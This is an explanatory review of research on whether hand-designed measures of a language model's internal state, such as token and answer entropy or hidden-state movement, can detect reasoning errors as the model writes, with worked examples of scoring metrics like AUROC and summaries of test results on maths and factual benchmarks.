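# Can hand-designed measures of a neural network's internal state flag reasoning failures in real time?

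## What are these metrics, and what would it mean for one to work?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens, and the reasoning may go wrong anywhere in it. As the model writes, it also computes many internal values that never appear in the text. Researchers have proposed formulas that condense these values into one score, hoping the score will shift when the reasoning fails.

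A hand-designed metric is a formula of this kind that a person fixes in advance. The person may use data, but only to choose a layer, a direction or a threshold. A monitor is a metric combined with a threshold for raising an alarm. Monitors are attractive because they take little extra work. The network computes the internal values anyway, whereas a second model or a human reader has to go through the trace separately.

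### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture. In the prompt "7 × 8 =", for example, the last token is the equals sign. The model first replaces this token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in which this list has 3,584 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in that model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes each layer as refining the representation a little further.

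A layer has two parts. In the first, several attention heads compare the current token with the tokens up to that point. Each head gives every one of them a share of its attention, the shares adding up to 1, and carries over information in those proportions. A feed-forward network then processes the result at this position alone, through a wide row of units with a nonlinear activation function. The layer adds both outputs to the vector it received:

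new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, another matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Ideally, most of the probability falls on "56". The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

The matrices in this account are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The hidden states, attention shares and probabilities are activations, which differ from token to token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the two in its notation: each head has one set of query, key and value matrices, but there is a hidden state for each position at each layer. Attention shares are usually called "attention weights", but they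 are activations too. Only activations can signal a mistake in a particular trace. A model with 28 layers and 3,584 entries per hidden state has about 100,000 hidden-state values per token, not counting attention shares or feed-forward units.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, sort the methods of this field by the point in the computation at which they take their reading. For the families of hand-designed metrics the points are these:

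| Family | What goes into the formula | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and other attention structure | Attention shares over the tokens so far | Inside a layer, in its heads |
| Unit saturation | Responses of single units | Inside a layer, in the feed-forward network |
| Activation sparsity | Feed-forward values or hidden-state entries | Inside a layer or at its output |
| Size and movement of hidden states | Hidden states of neighbouring tokens or layers | Between layers |
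| Layer settling | Hidden state, or the token it would predict, after each layer | Between layers |
| Token entropy | Next-token probabilities | After the last layer |
| Answer entropy | Probabilities of whole final answers | After the last layer, with the trace broken off for an answer |

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and about 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, given the question and the steps so far.

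A sparsity score depends on exactly where in the network it is measured. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes sparsity as the proportion of feed-forward activations close to zero, but its formula counts the entries of the layer's output that lie within 0.01 of zero. A result for one need not hold for the other. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures movement as the distance between the hidden states of adjacent tokens, weighted toward the layers that change the vector most and averaged over the trace.

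A trained probe uses the same activations, but its formula is fitted to data. Researchers fit a small classifier to examples with labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", and this determines how much each of the 3,584 entries counts. The distinction between hand-designed formulas and trained probes is not perfectly sharp, because some attention formulas rely on a validation set to choose which heads to include. Pure formulas are the minority among methods that use the network's internal state. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 34 of 41 methods that use hidden states and 25 of 28 that use attention or feed-forward components are surrogates, which generally means that they use a model fitted to labels.

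### Three kinds of failure

"Reasoning failure" can mean a wrong final answer, a wrong intermediate step, or a trace that never reaches an answer. Papers often don't distinguish between these. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026), for instance, reports detecting reasoning errors, which it defines as incorrect final answers.

Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and, at olympiad level, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Solutions with a wrong answer but no wrong step that the annotators could find made up less than 1%,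 and the team discarded them. An alarm on a flawed derivation that ends in the right answer therefore counts as a hit if the labels describe steps, but as a false alarm if they describe answers.

Zheng and colleagues mark only the first erroneous step because it is hard to say whether the steps after it are right or wrong. If a step sets x to 2 where it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless but give a wrong result. The team still dropped about 30% of solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed, so the remaining solutions are the clearer cases.

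Models also repair their own mistakes. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a student model that got stuck in a loop after an error. Its teacher model, continuing from the same truncated trace, found and fixed the mistake and reached the correct answer. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) label each step and, separately, whether the reasoning up to that step has gone off track as a whole. The second label can return to "sound", which allows for such recoveries. For a distilled DeepSeek model, 13.7% of steps were wrong or unsupported, 27.6% of the partial traces counted as off track, and 48.3% of final answers were wrong. Another language model, Claude 4.5, assigned the labels and experts reviewed a sample, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution, but the gaps between them are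 too wide for labelling noise alone to explain.

Reasoning traces that reach the token limit before finishing can account for most of the failures in a test. Oladri and colleagues ran their model on 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model was still reasoning at the limit in 43.5% of runs. Accuracy was 11.5% in these runs and 96.5% in those that finished. This is one small model on one benchmark, and a rerun on the same problems put the unfinished share at 38%. Studies also differ in whether they count such failures. Oladri and colleagues include unfinished runs in their accuracy, while Wang and colleagues exclude truncated generations and those without a readable answer. A metric that detects endless loops would therefore look valuable only in the first study.

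### What counts as real time

A metric works in real time if a program can compute it from the text generated so far, soon enough for a person or another program to act on it, for example by stopping the run, going back a few steps or calling in a checker.

A measurement made after the fact can still pass the test. In a transformer of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so Wang and colleagues can pass the finished text through the model once more and recover the internal state at each moment of writing. A score fails if its formula needs later tokens. For example, the same team compares traces of different lengths at 101 evenly spaced positions, which cannot be located until the trace has ended. Methods that sample many complete answers and compare their meanings fail for the same reason, and they also require several times the computation.

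Furuya and Tanimura's movement score is a borderline case because it averages over the finished trace, though a running average would be easy to compute. The running average probably wouldn't be much use early on, since in the small reasoning model where the researchers first saw the pattern, correct and incorrect runs differed mainly near the end. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) proposes a formula that meets the definition as is. It is designed to detect a sudden reversal in the direction of the hidden state between consecutive generation steps, at a layer about halfway through the network.

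*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) gives a sense of the speed required. It tests an outside checker that interrupts the model as it writes. Each check took about 22–25 milliseconds of processor time, and a correction discarded only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average. The paper also replays the same detection rule on answers the model had completed without interruption. Such a replay shows whether an alarm would have sounded, but not whether acting on it would have saved the answer, because an intervention changes everything the model writes afterwards.

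Some failures may not be visible early. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases in which a model locks onto a wrong path near the start from cases in which uncertainty builds up throughout. When the model commits early, tokens after that point make detection worse, but when uncertainty builds up, detection is best with the full trace, which a real-time monitor does not have.

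### Scoring the score

Suppose a metric gives ten answers the following suspicion scores, and four of the answers are in fact wrong.

| Answer | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | wrong |
| B | 0.85 | right |
| C | 0.80 | wrong |
| D | 0.71 | wrong |
| E | 0.60 | right |
| F | 0.52 | right |
| G | 0.45 | right |
| H | 0.33 | wrong |
| I | 0.21 | right |
| J | 0.10 | right |

At a threshold of 0.55, the monitor flags answers A to E. It catches three of the four wrong answers, a recall of 75%. Three of the five answers it flags are wrong, a precision of 60%. It also flags two of the six right answers, a false-positive rate of 33%. At a threshold of 0.75, it flags only A, B and C, which lowers the false-positive rate to 17% but also lowers recall to 50%. To catch H, a confident error, the threshold must drop to 0.33, where the monitor also flags four of the six right answers.

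AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. The four wrong answers and six right answers here form 24 pairs. A outranks all six right answers, C and D outrank five each, and H outranks two, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report an AUROC of 0.95 for a trained probe on whole traces and 0.79 from the first step.

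Papers differ on what they call a "positive". In the example it is an error, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Liang and colleagues, like much of the literature on model confidence, call an output positive when it is correct. AUROC is the same under both conventions if the score is also reversed, but under the second a false positive is an error that the metric missed.

### What "reliably" asks for

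A good AUROC shows discrimination, meaning that wrong cases tend to score higher than right ones. It doesn't show whether any single threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms, and a monitor has to run at a single threshold. Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures such as AUROC. Omitting results at a threshold matters more when errors are rare, because precision falls even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

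Timeliness is a separate demand, and it can conflict with the others. Lu and colleagues tested their step-level probe on the early, middle and late parts of traces from a Llama model. AUROC was higher in the early third (about 0.89) than in the late third (about 0.82), but at a fixed threshold the probe caught only about a third of the early errors and more than 80% of the late ones. AUROC alone would therefore overstate how well the probe catches early errors in practice.

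A working metric should also be stable across models, subjects and kinds of problem. Furuya and Tanimura's score separates right from wrong most clearly in the Qwen3 family, where they first observed the pattern, less clearly in other reasoning models, and weakly in models without reasoning training or on subjects such as history and law. Even where the ranking carries over to a new model or subject, the threshold may not, because a distance between hidden states has no natural scale. A value that indicates a likely failure in one model can be ordinary in another.

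## Why should a model's entropy track whether it is right?

Entropy is computed only from the model's own probabilities, so it can be low even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model that gives "54" a probability of 0.99 as the product of 7 and 8 has very low entropy. Still, many studies find that low or falling entropy correlates with correct answers. *ERR+* (2026), for example, calls drops in token entropy a reliable indicator of reasoning quality. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that this work exploits the correlation without explaining it. An explanation would help predict which models and problems an entropy monitor should work for.

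### Entropy can fall while the answer gets worse

In symbols, the entropy of answers with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose a model has three candidate answers and gives the true one a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 1.09 nats, just below the maximum for three answers. A few steps later, the model gives 0.90 to one of the wrong answers and 0.05 to each of the others, including the true one. The entropy is now about 0.39 nats, and it would be the same if the true answer had risen to 0.90, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability.

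Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore distinguish answer entropy from true-answer gain, the change in the true answer's log probability. In the example, answer entropy falls by 0.69 nats, while the true-answer gain is ln(0.05/0.40), or −2.08.

They prove with a smaller example that answer entropy can fall every time without the true answer becoming more likely on average. A model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its next token is equally likely to move the true answer's probability to 0.9 or to 0.1. Either way, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. The true answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 nats in the first case and falls by 1.61 in the second, an average change of −0.51.

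The result is different if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose that, over many such questions, the answer that reaches 0.9 is correct nine times out of ten. The average gain is then 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats, which equals the drop in entropy. For a calibrated model, falling entropy therefore measures progress toward the truth on average.

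### Calibration weakens when models reason

There is a plausible reason to expect calibration from ordinary training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. If the model puts 70% on its most likely answer for questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, lowering the 70% would reduce its training loss, so training should remove such easily corrected errors. But to make the correction, the model has to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. That is feasible for the capital of France, but usually not for a maths problem that takes many steps.

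Their experiments fit this account. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 responses per question. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, but they were poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned step by step. Many models trained further to follow instructions were also miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

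Answer entropy can also be high on questions a model can solve, as it was when base models reasoned through grade-school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Calibration may well justify trusting entropy for short factual answers, but it gives little reason to rely on entropy when monitoring long reasoning traces.

### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

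Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead state the missing link as a condition, the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. It holds if, on average, the continuations that lower answer entropy also raise the log-probability of the true answer, though single steps may still mislead. The two-answer example above violates the condition because the average gain in log-probability is negative even though entropy always falls.

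The April 2026 version of their paper put the assumption differently: the reasoning so far must carry some information about the true answer. That version also derives a lower limit on the error rate from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For N possible answers,

error rate ≥ (H − ln 2) / ln(N − 1)

With 100 possible answers and 3 nats of remaining uncertainty, even the best possible guesser is wrong at least half the time. At 0.69 nats or below, this lower limit on the error rate is zero or negative. The inequality therefore rules out high accuracy when uncertainty is high, but guarantees nothing when it is low. H here is the uncertainty of an ideal observer who knows how traces relate to true answers across many questions, not the model's own entropy. An overconfident model can have far lower entropy than that observer.

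Training might make the assumption true. In human-written solutions, the answer usually becomes more predictable as the solution proceeds. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a model has the same property if it imitates such text closely enough. The proof assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human text and the model's text is small. This divergence measures how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another. Standard inequalities then limit how much the two entropies can differ. If they differ little enough, the model's partial traces remain informative about the answer.

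The guarantee is loose, because the entropy inequality in the proof allows two distributions over 1,000 outcomes with a divergence of only 0.02 nats to differ in entropy by about one nat. More importantly, the "answer" in the theorem is the one the model goes on to give, whether or not it is correct. A model that always adds fractions by adding their numerators and denominators would satisfy the theorem, since anyone who read half of its trace could predict its wrong answer.

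Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In April they wrote that the assumption "naturally emerges" when a model learns from human reasoning. In the revised version they no longer claim to derive it from any training objective. They suggest that later training on correct solutions may make entropy track correctness, and they go on to test this in real models.

### The test on sixteen models

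The researchers tested sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (both arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science) and the algebra part of MATH. For each question, a model wrote one reasoning trace. The researchers cut the trace off at evenly spaced checkpoints and had the model continue from each one sixteen times. They estimated each answer's probability as the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that ended in it. If twelve of sixteen end in "18", that answer gets 0.75.

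From these estimates they computed two numbers per checkpoint: the answer entropy, and the surprisal of the true answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The alignment coefficient is the correlation between the two along a trace, averaged over questions. It is positive if the true answer becomes more likely as entropy falls, and negative if it becomes less likely. These are the values for the six models that the team tested both as base models and after instruction tuning:

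| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Over all four benchmarks, tuning raised the coefficient in 23 of 24 comparisons, the exception being LLaMA-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where both values are very uncertain. Among the seven base models, four have clearly negative coefficients on GSM8K and the 34-billion-parameter Yi model is at zero, but both Qwen models are strongly positive, so pretraining alone can evidently be enough for some models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B has a higher coefficient on every benchmark than DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, the only model with reinforcement learning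 for reasoning, so the table does not support the team's conclusion that models optimised for reasoning align best.

To see whether tuning causes the change, the researchers trained the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked GSM8K solutions and measured the coefficient every 25 training steps. The coefficient started negative, rose steadily until it was positive, and stayed positive. They also shuffled the tokens of each partial trace on 100 GSM8K problems. Shuffling reduced the coefficient of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled from 0.80 to 0.02 and had similar effects on three other models, so the length of the partial trace alone can't explain the alignment.

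The comparison between base and tuned models is complicated by the scoring, because the team counted all outputs without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. Suppose a base model rambles and none of its sixteen early continuations reaches an answer. The entropy is zero, and so is the true answer's share. Later, some continuations do produce answers, so the entropy and the true answer's share both rise. The coefficient comes out negative even though the model is getting closer to the solution. Training on GSM8K solutions also teaches a model to end with a number in a fixed format, which would remove this effect even if its reasoning stayed the same. We therefore can't tell from the coefficients alone whether the difference between base and tuned models comes from their reasoning or from how they format answers.

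These results are compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are the best calibrated, although the two seem to point in opposite directions. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy across questions, while the alignment coefficient follows one trace from checkpoint to checkpoint. A tuned model can be overconfident throughout a trace and still become more confident as it approaches the right answer.

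In models with strong alignment, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also found that correct traces gained most of their information about the answer earlier than incorrect ones. On GSM8K, answer entropy distinguished correct from incorrect traces well before the answer appeared. Both patterns weakened or disappeared where alignment was absent. To find out whether alignment is strong or absent, a user needs problems with known answers from the same domain.

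The team states that the experiments do not test the assumption directly. A direct test would take too much computation, because it would have to estimate, at every step, the average true-answer gain over all continuations that lower entropy. The correlation coefficient is also undefined when all sixteen continuations agree at every checkpoint, because entropy then never varies. This includes cases where the model is certain of a wrong answer from the start.

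### The sign can flip on harder problems

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled has a coefficient of 0.795 on GSM8K and −0.775 on MATH, so falling entropy is associated with a higher likelihood of the true answer on GSM8K and a lower likelihood on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute negative values on MATH to a mismatch between the problems' difficulty and the model's capability.

An example with two candidate answers shows how such a mismatch could reverse the sign. Entropy falls whenever the model moves further toward the answer it already favours. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.80, and the next step will change that to 0.95 or 0.65. Entropy starts at 0.50 nats and falls to 0.20 if the true answer becomes more likely, but rises to 0.65 if it becomes less likely. Now suppose the probability starts at 0.20 and will change to 0.05 or 0.35. The entropies are the same,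 but entropy now falls when the true answer becomes less likely. If this is the main mechanism, the coefficient largely reflects whether the model already tends to favour the right answer. A monitor would need that information in advance, although it is what the monitor is supposed to provide.

However, lack of capability probably doesn't explain the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that 7-billion-parameter R1 models trained to write less solved about 90% of MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the benchmark, in roughly 1,400 to 2,000 tokens. The much smaller instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B also has a positive coefficient on the same algebra problems where DeepSeek-R1-Distilled has a strongly negative one.

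The length limit may explain more. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped generation at 600 tokens, and R1 models write long traces. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter R1 model got 2.4% of MATH500 problems right at a length of 1,024 tokens and 55.4% at about 3,460. At 600 tokens, many continuations probably ended without an answer and counted as null, which can produce a negative coefficient as described above. A rerun with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how much of the reversal remains.

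### Other measurements of answer entropy

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) supports the link on MATH problems solved by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, processed each solution step by step. After every step, Guo fed it the known correct answer and averaged the entropy of its predictions over the answer's tokens. On average, this entropy fell faster for solutions that ended correctly. For incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects, and in the easier ones it stayed higher than for correct solutions.

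This procedure needs the correct answer, so a live monitor couldn't use it. Guo also measured the probability of the correct answer and found no consistent difference between correct and incorrect solutions. The probability was often higher for the incorrect ones. So entropy separated the two groups on average, but apparently not through the mechanism that the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption proposes, in which the correct answer becomes more likely.

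Whether entropy falls steadily may matter more than how far it falls. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) measured entropy from five short completions drawn after every step of 300 GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The total drop had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06) and was slightly larger for wrong answers. But solutions in which entropy never rose from one step to the next were correct 68.8% of the time, against 46.8% for the rest.

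Of the 221 solutions whose entropy never rose, 69 were still wrong. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the gap of 22 percentage points shrank to an average of 9 in a rerun with three random seeds. Overall accuracy was 63% in the pilot, whereas Zhao's figures for the full benchmark imply about 90%, so the set-up seems to have affected the results considerably.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports a less favourable result. The researchers cut traces off at four points, appended a sentence that made the model conclude, and sampled eight answers each time to estimate entropy. Entropy fell along very similar curves across models and difficulty levels and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong, so they left it out of their further analysis. Their method forces an answer at each point, while Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues let the model keep reasoning,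 so the two estimates may differ.

No version of answer entropy can detect some errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning the model repeats in all fifteen additional samples. The estimated entropy of such an answer is zero. A model may also become certain by building on its first guess instead of examining it. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this by regressing the change in a model's stated belief on its starting belief. If new reasoning informs the model, its starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. A positive slope indicates that the model mostly reinforces what it already believed.

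### Answer entropy is too expensive for a live monitor

Sixteen continuations of up to 600 tokens each add as many as 9,600 tokens per checkpoint, and the experiments of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues took on the order of 1,000 hours on A100 processors. Zhao's five short completions use far fewer tokens, about 1,500 per question, but those questions were grade-school problems with few steps. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) proposes inserting the marker that ends the model's thinking and measuring the entropy of the next token, which requires no rollouts.

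A monitor can measure token entropy with almost no extra computation, but the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption does not cover it. A model about to answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris" may be quite uncertain about its next token but certain of its answer. It can also copy out a line of algebra with near certainty while still uncertain of the result. *Think Just Enough* (2025) found that the average entropy of Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, was nearly the same for right and wrong answers to graduate-level science questions (0.242 and 0.255, respectively).

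## How well does token entropy separate right answers from wrong ones?

The theory linking entropy to correctness covers answers, not tokens, so only tests can show how useful token entropy is. In tests so far, it detects errors moderately well on arithmetic word problems but barely better than chance on factual questions that invite a common mistake. Its main weakness is that it misses errors when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

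### From one value per token to one score

The entropy formula turns the model's next-token probabilities at each position into one value, and a monitor has to combine hundreds or thousands of these values. Suppose six tokens have entropies of 0.02, 0.01, 1.20, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04 nats. The mean is 0.22, the maximum is 1.20, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.44. The mean over a window of the last three tokens is 0.03.

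These summaries behave differently as the trace grows. If 594 more tokens follow at 0.02 nats each, the mean falls to 0.022, and the one uncertain token barely affects it. The maximum stays at 1.20. Adding tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it, so long traces tend to have higher maxima even if nothing goes wrong. A recent window suits a live alarm because it reacts quickly, but it no longer includes the uncertain token once the window moves past it.

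Log-probability uses only the token the model actually wrote. Its negative is the token's surprisal, and entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's mean surprisal, so it always ranks traces the same way as mean log-probability, but entropy can rank them differently. If the model writes a token with a probability of 0.6, the surprisal is 0.51 nats. The entropy is 0.67 nats if a single rival token has the other 0.4, but 2.15 if forty rivals have 0.01 each. Papers don't always distinguish entropy from surprisal. For example, *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "entropy" for the mean surprisal of the tokens written.

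A third group of scores looks at how improbable the alternatives are. *Deep Think with Confidence*, a 2025 method discussed below, takes the n most likely tokens at a position and averages their surprisals:

token confidence = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

With n = 2, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 2.31, so a high value means high confidence. "Self-certainty" takes the same average over the whole vocabulary. Apart from a constant, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's predicted distribution.

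All of these scores measure uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer, so a model can be nearly certain of the next token even when it is reasoning from a wrong value.

Conversely, entropy can be high when a model is correcting a mistake. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, studied words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a self-check. In the models that learned most from a set of 800 reasoning traces, these words had higher entropy than other tokens. A monitor that uses maximum token entropy may therefore flag a failure just as the model starts to look for a mistake.

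### Arithmetic word problems

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Qwen3-14B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, solved 500 GSM8K problems, always choosing the most likely token. It got 84.4% right and 78 wrong. The AUROC for detecting the wrong answers was 0.706 for mean entropy, 0.715 for its standard deviation and 0.724 for its maximum. Combining four entropy features did no better than the maximum alone. These estimates are rough because there were so few errors, and the 95% interval for the maximum is 0.650 to 0.793. Still, entropy did better than asking the model whether its answer was true, which had an AUROC of 0.608 on 200 of the problems.

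Liu also tested what happens if the system answers only when entropy is low and withholds the rest. Accuracy rose to 93.2% when it answered half of the problems. Converted into counts, the results show how entropy would work as an alarm on the withheld answers:

| Answers accepted, lowest entropy first | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
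|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 92.0% | 12 | 66 | 284 |
| 250 | 93.2% | 17 | 61 | 189 |
| 400 | 88.7% | 45 | 33 | 67 |
| 500 | 84.4% | 78 | 0 | 0 |

Flagging the 100 answers with the highest entropy catches 42% of the errors, but two of every three alarms are false. Flagging half of all answers catches 78% of the errors but also flags 45% of the correct answers. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little compute, but an alarm this unreliable would be a poor reason to stop the run.

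In the first row, 12 of the 150 answers with the lowest entropy were wrong (8%), compared with five of the next 100 (5%). The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that answers with very low entropy are more likely to be right than those with moderately low entropy.

The number of tokens in the response, a much simpler measurement, did better than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.849. Accepting the shorter half of the answers gave an accuracy of 96.0%, with 10 accepted errors instead of 17. On these problems, adding entropy to a classifier that already used length raised AUROC by just 0.002. Liu regards length as a proxy for difficulty and defends entropy by arguing that it also works on other tasks, where length does not.

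### Factual questions

The evidence for that defence is weak. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, Liu first reports an AUROC of 0.520 for token entropy. The figure is 0.571 when word overlap is used to judge correctness and 0.599 when a 3-billion-parameter model is the judge. That model agreed with labels based on the benchmark's reference answers only 77% of the time, so some of the apparent failure may be labelling error. But even at 0.599, entropy ranks a wrong answer above a right one only about six times in ten.

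Entropy separated right answers from wrong ones best in the smallest of three models. AUROC was 0.622 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 0.537 for Qwen3-4B and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. Liu suggests that the later stages of training make larger models uniformly fluent. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend with size, but the result gives no reason to expect entropy to work better in larger models.

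Liu offers another explanation for the low overall score. Entropy worked in 12 of 24 question categories, with an AUROC of 0.658. In the other 12 it was inverted, at 0.395, meaning the model was more certain when wrong. This division is probably not stable enough for a monitor to reverse its score for some subjects. The analysis covers 331 questions, about 14 per category, and an uninformative score would also land above 0.5 in roughly half of the categories. When Liu compared models, the direction agreed in only 42.9% of cases, about what chance would produce.

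Entropy also failed to show when a model lacked information. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, providing supporting documents raised F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, from 0.12 to 0.78. Yet mean entropy was lower on these questions than on TruthfulQA (0.147 against 0.188), and entropy predicted whether documents would help no better than chance (AUROC 0.485).

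Token entropy may work better on arithmetic than on short factual questions because a calculation that goes wrong often contains uncertain steps, each of which can raise the score. A short factual answer may depend on one name or one "yes", and if training has made the wrong one familiar, none of the tokens will look unusual.

### Longer reasoning

Kim and colleagues plotted the token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base over the steps of their solutions to the 2024 AIME (AIME24), and it fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. This conflicts with the explanation above, which predicts that entropy should work well on competition mathematics because the calculations are much longer. The evidence is a single figure without an AUROC, and average curves can hide some separation between individual traces. Still, it shows that steadily falling entropy doesn't necessarily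 mean a model is on the right track.

Kim and colleagues describe the typical failure as silent divergence, in which each step fits the one before but the solution moves away from the correct answer. GPT-5, used as a judge, labeled between 50% and 83% of incorrect responses, depending on the model and benchmark, as also breaking down visibly, for example through invented facts or endless repetition. In one trace, Qwen3-8B-Base was still restating the same algebraic identity at step 245. Repeated text is easy to predict, so token entropy should be very low in such a loop, and a monitor that flags only high entropy would miss the failure.

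Zhao and colleagues report better figures for reasoning models. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,000 problems from two distilled DeepSeek models and separated the thinking from the answer text that follows it. For the thinking, mean surprisal had an AUROC of 0.745 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.700 in the 7-billion one. For the answer text, it was 0.778 and 0.738. The answer text is probably more informative because it contains less of the harmless trial and error that raises surprisal. But the model writes it only after the thinking has ended, so a monitor that relies on it can hold back a wrong answer but can't interrupt the reasoning that leads there. The lower figures, for the thinking, are therefore the relevant ones for a live warning.

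Both pairs come from pooled problems of varying difficulty. Hard problems produce more wrong answers and more uncertain text, so entropy may partly be separating hard problems from easy ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones on the same problem.

The direction of the relationship can also depend on training. Zhao and colleagues found that wrong answers from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a mean surprisal 0.020 lower than right ones. After standard reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the mean surprisal of wrong answers was 0.011 higher, as expected. A monitor set up for the trained model would, on average, have rated the base model's right answers as more likely to be wrong than its wrong ones.

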